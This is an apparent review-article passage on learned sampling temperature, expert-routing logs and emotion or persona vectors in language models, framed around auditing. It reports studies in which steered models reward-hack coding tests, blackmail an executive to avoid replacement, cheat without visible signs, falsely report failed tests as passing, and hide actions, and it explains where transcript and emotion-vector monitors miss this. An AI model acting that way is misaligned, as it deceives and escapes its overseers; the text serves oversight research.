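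In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the temperature policy together with the model. At each token, the policy either keeps the previous temperature or draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. This matches the general form s(t) = g(s(t−1), x(t)) more closely than the other designs, which compute the temperature from scratch each time.

Persistence seems to help. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8% accuracy on three math benchmarks with this policy, 49.4% with one temperature per response and 47.9% with a new draw at every token. A smaller model also did best with the persistent version. The temperature was easier to interpret than in Su's adapter. It was higher on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower during calculations.

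The evidence that learned temperatures beat good fixed ones is still mixed. Dang and colleagues reported gains over fixed temperatures in their own tests. But in Zhou's comparison on six benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 38.8%, compared with 39.6% for training at a fixed temperature of 1.2 and 40.9% for Zhou's policy.

*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a clearer failure. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, and output is faster when their predictions match. Choosing the ideal temperature for each drafted token in hindsight would bring a large gain, but heads trained to predict it generally failed to capture that gain.

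### An exact meaning, but a narrow one

Temperature has one dimension, and top-p adds a second. Its meaning is more exact than that of any other learned signal so far, because anyone with the logits can calculate how a change from 0.5 to 1 changes the next token's probabilities. Some designs set it once per response, while AutoDeco sets a new temperature and top-p cutoff for every token.

Its direct reach is the narrowest of the designs. It can't change the ranking of the options, which the network has already settled.

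We therefore can't learn much about what a model is trying to do from its temperature. Suppose an agent gives "delete the file" a logit of 2 and "ask first" a logit of 0. It deletes the file 88% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. No temperature makes asking more likely than deleting. A low temperature makes a model more consistent, which is dangerous if its most likely action is harmful.

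### When the user no longer sets it

Several vendors have limited or removed users' control over temperature. Anthropic let developers set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the later Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1, because lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning. The developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting. Braintrust, a company that makes testing tools, advises sending a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when their reasoning is switched off.

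Users get a thinking or effort level instead. This controls how long the model may work on a hidden draft, not how random each word is (Economist Writing Every Day, *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products*, 2026).

None of these documents shows that the vendors' models choose their own temperatures. A hidden but constant temperature would simplify an audit, since there would be only one setting to test. But an auditor who requests temperature 0 and gets no error may record the test as greedy when the model was sampling at some other temperature.

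Even a known temperature may not produce the same randomness in every copy of a model. Companies often quantize models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) found in *TempQuant* that a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B at T = 0.6 was on average as random as the original at 0.74. The copy solved 24% of MATH problems at T = 0.6 with a cutoff of 0.95, and 51% at T = 1.01 with no cutoff. Much of the difference came from the copy repeating itself endlessly at the lower setting. The original's accuracy barely changed with temperature, so an auditor who tested only the original would not have learned that the setting mattered for the copy.

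A learned temperature makes a model's behavior in use differ more from its behavior in testing. Suppose at some step the logit of a harmless token is 6 points above that of a harmful one, and all other tokens have negligible probability.

| Temperature | Harmful token per million draws |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 1.5 | 18,000 |

An auditor who runs 1,000 trials at a temperature of 0.5 will almost certainly never see the harmful token. A deployed model that picks 1.5 at that step would produce it about 18 times in 1,000 trials. Zhou's policy can go that high, and it tends to choose higher temperatures for harder problems, so a test on easy problems would understate how random the model is on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that adaptive exploration may produce more unsafe intermediate output where nothing reliably checks the results.

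The auditor should therefore test the model with its temperature head attached and record the versions of both the head and the main weights. Logging the temperature at every token would then show whether the model in use stays within the range seen in testing. If the log also includes the logits, the auditor can use the calculation of Dang and colleagues to find how probable each recorded response would have been at other temperatures, without running the model again. This works only for recorded responses, so the auditor would need new samples to find responses that no test has produced but that the model may write at a higher temperature.

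## Does the router in a mixture-of-experts model act as a global state?

A router acts earlier than temperature, which takes effect after the network has ranked its options. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block of a transformer layer with many small networks, called experts, and the router chooses the few that process each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a current Chinese model, has 384 experts and uses six per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token, according to the web page *deepseek v4 pro*. Engineers like the design because it adds weights to a model with little extra computation per token. It also appeals to overseers because the choice of experts is explicit, so software can record every one.

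### One token and four experts

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out the steps as the Qwen3 models carry them out:

1. The router multiplies the token's activations h by a matrix R that has one row per expert. This gives every expert a score, s = Rh.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into weights g(i) with the softmax formula at a temperature of 1, applied to the chosen experts only.
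4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum Σ g(i) × E(i), where E(i) is the output of expert i.

Suppose there are four experts and k is 2. Each expert outputs a long list of numbers, but this example uses one number per expert.

| Expert | Score | Output if it runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6 | 0 |
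| 4 | −1.0 | 1 | 0 |

The layer outputs 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × (−2), or about 2.4. Experts 3 and 4 don't run.

Left alone, training tends to settle on a few favorite experts and leave the others undertrained. One remedy is an extra term in the loss that penalizes uneven use. Another, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, gives each expert a bias b that counts only in the choice:

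choose the k highest values of s(i) + b(i)

b(i) ← b(i) + η × sign(average load − load of expert i)

The constant η sets the size of each adjustment. If expert 2 has had too many tokens lately and expert 3 too few, their biases might be −0.1 and +0.1. Their adjusted scores are then 0.9 and 1.0, so expert 3 replaces expert 2. The weights still come from the original scores. They are now 0.75 and 0.25, and the output jumps from 2.4 to 4.5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its models use this method, along with a slight penalty that prevents extreme imbalance within a single text.

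### How long is a routing log?

A log that records the chosen experts has tokens × layers × k entries. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that gives:

| Model | Layers | Experts chosen per layer | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 2 of 8 | 64,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 4 of 32 | 96,000 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 8 of 64 | 128,000 |

A person couldn't read the raw record of the router's choices, but a program could search it. The record also contains a lot of information. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each layer's router picks four of 32 experts for each token. There are 35,960 ways to do this, so the choices across 24 layers could carry up to 363 bits per token. The routers pick some experts more often than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits. By comparison, identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

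Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from such logs. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages without access to the text, the scores or the activations. They trained it on 100 million tokens from the same model and gave it the selections from all 24 layers, so a partial log or an unfamiliar model would probably be harder to decode. Still, a company that keeps routing logs for its auditors should protect them as carefully as the conversations, because deleting only the text wouldn't protect users' privacy.

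### The router has no memory

Like a global state variable, routing affects much of the network, but only through thousands of separate choices, each for one token in one layer. These choices also don't persist. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the standard routing equation has no term for the previous step, so the router uses only the token's current activations.

The router's balancing bias comes closest to a state because it carries over from one training batch to the next. But it tracks how often each expert runs and holds no information about the current task.

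The router scores each token afresh, though its choices can look persistent. In Mixtral's later layers, for example, neighboring tokens often go to the same expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) offers a simple explanation for this kind of regularity. Multiplying by R is linear, so tokens with similar activations get similar scores. The paper also compares the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in code. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the two uses went to mostly the same experts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The context that distinguishes them persists in the activations, where attention carries it from token to token, and the router only responds to it. If an overseer forced one token through a different expert, later tokens might change indirectly, but the router would still score each of them afresh.

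A designer can add a global state variable to a mixture-of-experts model by giving every router the same short vector and keeping it constant for a whole conversation. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a layer called MixER whose router receives a context vector as well as the token. By contrast, the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 use a fixed formula to assign experts from the token's identity alone, so a log of the experts chosen there contains no information beyond the text itself.

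### What an expert's number means

A routing log would be more useful if each expert had one recognizable job, such as processing medical text. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether experts in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE have single jobs. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of fairly specific features. For every expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted the expert's use and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single job would have one group, and random assignment would give about 16.6 groups. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE in the deepest layers tested. One expert, for example, responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

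Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such odd combinations. Unrelated topics rarely appear together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. The pressure to use experts evenly may also contribute, because it spreads medical tokens over all the experts when a training batch is mostly about medicine.

A language model then wrote a description of each expert, and another model used it to predict when the expert would run. The score combines the share of "yes" predictions that were right with the share of actual uses that were caught, and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Always predicting "yes" would score 0.26, and lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. The descriptions therefore help predict when an expert will run, but slightly more than half of the "yes" predictions for gpt-oss-20b were wrong, which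 is too unreliable for an alarm.

Even the experts used most often may not indicate a text's subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared nine subject areas in three models and found that the sets of top experts overlapped by about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They normally recorded routing at the last token of each exam question. Multiple-choice questions probably end similarly in every subject, so the overlap may be lower elsewhere in a text. Models also differ. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) reports that Mixtral's developers found little specialization by subject, whereas OLMoE's found clearer patterns.

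The experts a model uses on a prompt also poorly predict the ones it uses in the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, and the deeper layers used nearly identical experts for both. The experts differed clearly only as the model wrote its answer to the question. In another test, two different models' solutions to the same math problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as one model's solutions to different problems.

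*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that safety-relevant differences in routing were subtle, spread over many experts and dependent on depth. The routing analysis covered only 20 prompts, so it could have missed a clearer pattern, but it provides no evidence for a single "danger expert" whose activation could be spotted in a log.

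### Moving a token toward one expert

Experts are easier to interpret if they are very simple. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a language model with 1,024 tiny experts in each of its eight layers. Every expert responds to one direction in the activations and adds one direction to the residual stream. The router gives each token a vector of 64 numbers and picks the experts whose own vectors are closest to it in direction.

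Each expert's role was judged from a list of the words that its output makes more likely. One expert's list began with "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". About 15% of the 8,192 experts had lists that clearly fit a single category, and 65% had moderately mixed lists. Most of the rest either turned one kind of content into another or handled very common tokens and fragments.

Steering then means moving the token's position toward the position c of a chosen expert:

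new position = normalize(position + λ × c)

If the two positions have length 1 and are at right angles, setting λ to 1 raises their cosine from 0 to 0.71, which can easily bring the expert into the chosen set. With λ at 1 and an expert for time-related words as the target, the total probability of such words rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on prompts chosen to suit that category. The model also predicted the actual text better, so the change didn't simply damage the model. On a broader set of 44 prompts, including some about recipes and chemical formulas, the probability rose in 98% of cases, with a median increase of 321%.

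Time words were one of the best cases. Steering toward a legal expert raised the probability of legal words by 19%, and steering toward a military expert raised that of military words by 20%. Ternovtsii and Bilak suspect that safety-relevant content is more widely distributed. Two controls in the same layer also interfered with each other. Steering toward a time expert raised the probability of time words by 567% on its own, but by only 41% when combined with steering toward a geographic expert in the same layer. The increase was still 513% when the second expert was a number expert in a different layer. An overseer using several such controls would have to test them in combination.

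The persistent variable in this experiment is λ, which a person sets and can hold constant for a whole text while the router still chooses experts for each token. Steering worked about as well with ordinary linear routers, but finding the right expert required test runs, whereas the geometric design lets a researcher look it up.

The model had only 76 to 84 million parameters, depending on the version, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim about models with billions of parameters or with larger experts. The mixed experts in gpt-oss-20b are a reason for caution about extending the findings to such models, because an expert that handles both preprocessor directives and spices would be hard to reconcile with them.

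### Steering the activations disturbs the routing

Most steering leaves the router alone and adds a vector u to the activations, whether to make a model more truthful or to push it along an emotion direction. But the router receives those activations too, and computes

R(h + u) = Rh + Ru

The scores shift unless Ru is zero. In the four-expert example, adding 0.2 to expert 3's score is enough for it to replace expert 2. The token then goes through an expert that may not have been running when researchers measured the activations used to calculate u.

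*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much changes in expert choice weaken steering in Mixtral. Four common steering methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average. With the expert choices kept the same as in an unsteered run, the average rose to 51.8%.

Their own method removes the part of u that affects the router's scores. This restricts u only slightly, because Mixtral's activations have 4,096 dimensions and its router has eight rows, so at least 4,088 dimensions have no effect on the scores. The altered activations could still change router scores in later layers, so the method first runs the model without steering, stores the scores, and then corrects the activations in selected later layers so that the scores there match the stored ones.

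Across six models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%, compared with 42.2% for a standard steering method. Protecting the routing probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the result also depended on how the team calculated u. With the simplest calculation, a difference of averages, the protected version reached 46.5%.

The method was less precise when the team used it to replace individual facts, so stable routing evidently doesn't confine a change to its target. The model preferred the new fact in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%, but it kept the right answer on neighboring facts in only 22.9%, down from 85.0%.

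Zhang and colleagues also found that routing follows the topic of a request more than the model's response to it. They added a fixed prefix to harmless coding and translation requests to make the model decline them. This hardly changed the routing, whereas switching from coding to translation changed it substantially. A log of the routing might therefore show that an agent was writing code but give little sign of whether it was doing what the user had asked.

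### What an auditor can get from the log

A routing log records exactly which experts ran, which makes it useful for measuring test coverage. An auditor could compare the experts that handled the test cases with those in use after deployment. If users' requests often reach experts that the tests rarely touched, the tests should be extended. The test cases should include the model's own answers. In gpt-oss-20b, removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers made little difference on prompts alone, but a large difference once the text included answers.

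If the log includes the scores, it can also help to flag unfamiliar input. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled and reversed ordinary texts, the routers' highest probabilities fell. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* similarly feeds the unchanged routing of models that handle images to a detector, whose output selects a prompt for reviewing the answer. Neither use requires knowing what the experts do.

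An auditor needs the router's choices to be recorded while the model runs, because rerunning a saved conversation could produce different ones. Ma and colleagues generated answers with one software system, then ran the same text through the same model in another. About 10% of the routers chose differently, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Tiny rounding differences can change the choice when two experts are nearly tied, as experts 2 and 3 are in the example. Saving the choices and reusing them during reinforcement learning slowed Ma and colleagues' training by only 3.45%, so recording is practical, and *RoutePack* (2026) builds on the same kind of record. DeepSeek-V4's developers instead prevent the mismatch with software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use.

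Even a perfect log doesn't show whether the router chose well. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the chosen experts with sampled alternatives for the same token. The router's choice was generally good where the model was confident, but on difficult tokens it was rarely among the best of the alternatives. Behavior can also change without any change in the log, because steering of the kind in RARE can alter an answer while the protected layers use exactly the same experts.

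Assigning experts to named topics would make the routing log much easier to read. If a designer trained a model to send legal text to one expert in each layer, the share of tokens sent to those experts would be a single number per conversation, and blocking them would be a simple control. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that routing won't match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. Even with such training, the model could still process legal content outside the legal experts, since attention and any shared experts process every token whatever the router chooses. Someone would have to check that blocking the legal experts removed the model's ability to handle legal text and left its other abilities intact.

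Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They identified experts that the model used mainly for one language, blocked them in the early, middle or late layers, and gave the model math problems in that language.

| Layers with blocked experts | Swahili | Bengali | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
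| Early | 6.8% | 53.6% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 48.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Late | 20.4% | 72.4% | 94.4% |

Blocking the experts of other languages had little effect on average, so "Swahili" would be a fairly good name for the Swahili experts in the early layers. "English" would be a misleading name for the English experts there, because blocking them lowered performance by less than a point, even though English and Chinese had the most experts of their own. An overseer who switched off an expert named "English" would find that the model still worked well in English.

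## Do language models already have state variables that nobody designed?

Engineers know where to read a router because they built it, but researchers have to search for an implicit state, like the one in the frozen network that Jane Wang and colleagues trained. The most detailed search in a language model so far was for emotions.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They use the term for behavior that resembles how a person acts when feeling an emotion and that depends on the model's internal representation of that emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

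### From stories to 171 directions

The team listed 171 emotion words. For each one, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances. The team then recorded the model's residual-stream activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

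v(e) = (average activation on stories about e) − (average over all emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Other confounds could remain, so the team also recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations. They found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those activations and removed those directions from every emotion vector. If a vector were (3, 4) and neutral text varied only along the first coordinate, the cleaned vector would be (0, 4).

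Projecting an activation onto v(e) measures the emotion, and adding v(e) to the activation steers the model toward it. At a steering strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

Several checks suggest the vectors track meaning as well as wording. In one, a cheerful user writes that a dose of Tylenol has taken all the pain away. Increasing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" reading in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

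The vectors also affect the model's stated preferences among activities. The team had it choose one activity from every possible pair in a set of 64, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector on an activity's tokens raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity chosen half the time over an alternative would now be chosen 77% of the time.

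### Valence and arousal

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. For the 171 emotion vectors, the first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlated with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81. The second component correlated with ratings of arousal, or intensity, at 0.66. Valence and arousal are the two main dimensions in many psychological models of emotion.

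Valence seems to be a general feature of language models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training, and found a correlation of 0.72. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. Arousal is less stable. In Gemma, it appeared only in late layers and only when Hollowell used the full set of emotions. Van der Ben's team found that it depended on which model had written the stories.

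This geometry is weak evidence for an emotional state, because much of it is already present in the word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer runs. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's embeddings. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry as a sanity check and rely on steering to show that the vectors affect the model's behavior.

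### Steering toward desperation

The team tested for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without solving the problem. They used seven coding tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. As the strength of "desperate" steering increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing "calm" steering over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

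In another test, the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This test used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized such scenarios as tests so readily that it never blackmailed anyone in them.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate", strength 0.05 | 72% |
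| Away from "desperate", strength 0.05 | 0% |
| Toward "calm", strength 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", strength 0.05 | 66% |

These effects are large for a control that changes only one number, and they extend to ordinary conversation. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed. With "loving" at +0.1 it encouraged the belief, and at −0.1 it disagreed more bluntly. Across similar cases, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher.

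#### Cheating without visible signs

One coding task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sums almost instantly. The unsteered model used this formula in 30% of runs, and with "desperate" at +0.05 it did so in every run. The steered model's function checked only ten entries before applying the formula, so it would give wrong answers for many other lists. The model's reasoning stayed composed, with no sign of desperation in the transcript.

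Steering the model away from "calm" also led it to cheat every time, but those transcripts showed obvious signs, including capitalized outbursts and an explicit question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Screening transcripts for agitation would have caught those runs but missed the ones steered toward "desperate".

#### More of an emotion doesn't always mean more of its effect

Steering toward "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a steering strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model was so enraged in tone that it told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over the executive. An evaluation that counted only blackmail would have wrongly rated this behavior as safer.

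Suppressing "nervous" also raised the blackmail rate. The steered model sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations, whereas the unsteered model usually voiced some concern even when it blackmailed. A developer might turn nervousness down to make an assistant sound more assured and, in doing so, remove some of its hesitation about harmful acts. Valence alone doesn't predict such effects, since steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail.

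### A state that the model has to rebuild

The emotion readings don't seem to persist the way a global state variable can. They follow the emotion relevant to the current token and the words about to come. When a user's message and the expected reply differed in emotion, the readings changed at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply began. Readings at that colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

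Some context does carry over. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two versions of a message, which first said that a couple's marriage had been going either well or badly and then continued with identical sentences about an anniversary party. In the later layers, a small difference in "happy" persisted throughout the shared sentences and became large again at the colon.

The team also searched directly for a lasting state. They wrote dialogues in which a character feels one of 15 emotions but may hide it or talk about something else, and trained a probe to identify the emotion. The probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But its readings on ordinary documents were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

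A transformer doesn't need a lasting variable of this kind. For each token, every layer stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which attention can use when the model processes later tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may retrieve an emotion from this store when it becomes relevant. They contrast this with brains, which maintain a state through recurrent activity and neuromodulation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) similarly describe attention as carrying belief-like and intention-like features forward from earlier tokens.

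Models appear to handle other changing facts this way too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts that change the states of several boxes. The models worked out the state of the box in question at the end, processing the changes in parallel, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. A probe halfway through the text would therefore not have detected an up-to-date record.

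A measurement of a model's activations that builds up over many turns can look like a stored quantity. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations on stories about everyday jobs going badly, such as tuning a neglected piano, with those on stories about jobs going well, and called the difference "task badness". In Qwen3.6-27B, the task badness reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' length over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible coding task, then dropped to 0.8% afterward.

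But task badness also rose when the team showed the model failing test output and a sentence saying that its fix had failed for the Nth time. It increased with N up to about ten failures, while changing the number of seconds the test took had no comparable effect. The model can therefore compute the value from the text it is given, without carrying it over from earlier turns.

An overseer can read an emotion as a single number at each token, but the information behind that number is spread over a store that grows with the conversation. No known variable can be set to "calm" once and left there. Steering has to continue while the model works, and after steering stops, later tokens can still draw on the text written under its influence.

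The closest thing a language model has to a lasting mood may be in its weights. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that made it an assistant. Readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" rose, while those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" fell. The shifts were similar on neutral and challenging prompts (correlation 0.90), so training had changed the model's baseline across situations.

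### Character traits and the Assistant Axis

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are state-like directions that represent character traits rather than emotions. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. It produces one group of responses that show the trait and one that doesn't, and the vector is the difference between their average activations. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, suppress it while the model runs, or counteract a change of character caused by further training.

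This method requires someone to name the trait first. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead studied how characters differ in general. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Combining five prompts with 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged how fully each response adopted the role, and the team averaged the activations from responses that adopted it at least partly.

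Principal component analysis of these averages gave a similar first component in all three models. Bards and ghosts were near one end, and evaluators and consultants near the other. The models' normal assistant character lay almost at the consultants' end, just 3% of the range from the edge. On the other components it was nowhere near an edge. The team then defined the axis directly:

Assistant Axis = (average activation as the normal assistant) − (average over fully played roles)

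This direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component at each model's middle layer. The structure seems to come mostly from the original training on text, since the components in Gemma's base version were nearly identical.

Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to take on another identity. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which limits how far a model moves from its normal position on the axis.

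In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their assistant character on coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved. If the drift came from a stored value that each message pushed a little further, the message should predict the movement better than the position. The model instead seems to recompute its position mostly from scratch, so the drift may come largely from the user's messages, which themselves depend on the conversation so far.

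### Emotions or situations?

The label "desperate" may be misleading even though steering with that vector works. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that emotion vectors capture these because people describe situations in emotional language. Steering with "desperate" would then work because the vector partly overlaps with "no options left". Emotion probes would miss any aspect of a situation that has no emotional counterpart.

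Peiris draws on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for unpleasant ones reduced them, yet desperation rose before reward hacking. "Perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as "paranoia". Peiris thinks both put the model in a situation that calls for care. Someone who favors the emotional reading can reply that different emotions have different effects, but Peiris objects that this makes the reading hard to disprove.

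Two of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. The first is that real desperation should have been visible in the list-summing transcripts. But the same vector did make the model's reasoning frantic in the blackmail scenario, so its effect on tone may depend on the task. The second is based on a case in which "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers too.

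Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues made a more direct comparison on a coding task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time. They subtracted various directions from the model's activations, each scaled to a quarter of the activations' length. They also split task badness into a mood part, which lies within the space covered by 53 emotion vectors, and a task part, which is the rest.

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
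|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, task part only | 70% |
| Task badness, mood part only | 33% |

Task badness reduced cheating more than desperation did, which favors the situational reading. But the mood part of task badness reduced cheating much more than the task part did, which favors the emotional reading. The split can't settle which reading is right, because any feature of a situation that usually accompanies an emotion will be counted as mood.

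When the team steered more strongly, subtracting a task badness vector half as long as the activations, cheating stopped completely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. Subtracting desperation that strongly also interfered with the model's recognition of failure. The desperation vector therefore seems to affect what the model recognizes about its situation as well as how it reacts.

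The results also vary between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. In Gemma-4-31B, steering with task badness or desperation had no effect on a business task where it was unclear whether opening a competitor's file broke the rules.

Peiris proposes that Anthropic use existing records to check how emotion vectors behaved during two episodes of concealment described in the Mythos Preview report, one of which involved code that erased itself. Anthropic's researchers found active sparse autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion in these episodes, but the report gives no emotion vector readings for them. If those readings are flat, what matters for safety in these episodes lies outside the emotion vectors, and a monitor based on those vectors would miss it. If the readings change along with the concealment features,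 Peiris would count that as evidence for the emotional interpretation.

The second outcome would be less conclusive, because situations and emotions usually occur together. To separate them, researchers would need stories about calm characters with no options left and desperate characters with plenty. They could extract a direction for each factor and steer with each on the same tasks. The situational reading would be right if the "no options left" direction from stories about calm characters increased cheating, while the "desperate" direction from stories about characters with options had no effect. The reverse result would support the emotional reading.

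### A concept or a state of the agent?

The emotion vectors may not represent a state of the model itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) points out that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a fictional character. Sofroniew and colleagues found that this happens with the emotion vectors. The model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, and it uses the same two sets whether the speakers are the user, the assistant or invented characters.

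This affects monitoring. A high "desperate" reading during a user's message about an eviction reflects the user's situation. Even if a monitor took readings only during the assistant's own words, the assistant might be writing a story about a desperate person, so someone would still have to check the text before treating the reading as a warning.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that evidence of emotion would have to show a sustained reorganization of processing. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for the whole episode. They argue that Claude's vectors merely change what the model writes, as any other feature of the context would. They also state that the model's attention doesn't narrow, but the Anthropic study didn't measure this. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*,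 more cautiously treats effects on attention, memory and judgment as untested.

In one of several experiments Williams suggests, the model has three unlabeled buttons. One button shifts its activations along the candidate direction, another shifts them the opposite way, and the third does nothing. If the direction works like pleasure and displeasure, the model should come to prefer the button that shifts it toward pleasure, especially when it starts from an unpleasant state. The model would write nothing between choices, so that it couldn't simply react to its own words.

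Zare asks whether a system distinguishes events it caused from events it only read about. Researchers could test this by giving a model a log of 20 failed attempts, presented either as its own work or as a colleague's. If the vector's readings and the model's rate of cheating were the same in both cases, the vector would represent failure in general. A difference would be some evidence that the vector tracks the model's own record.

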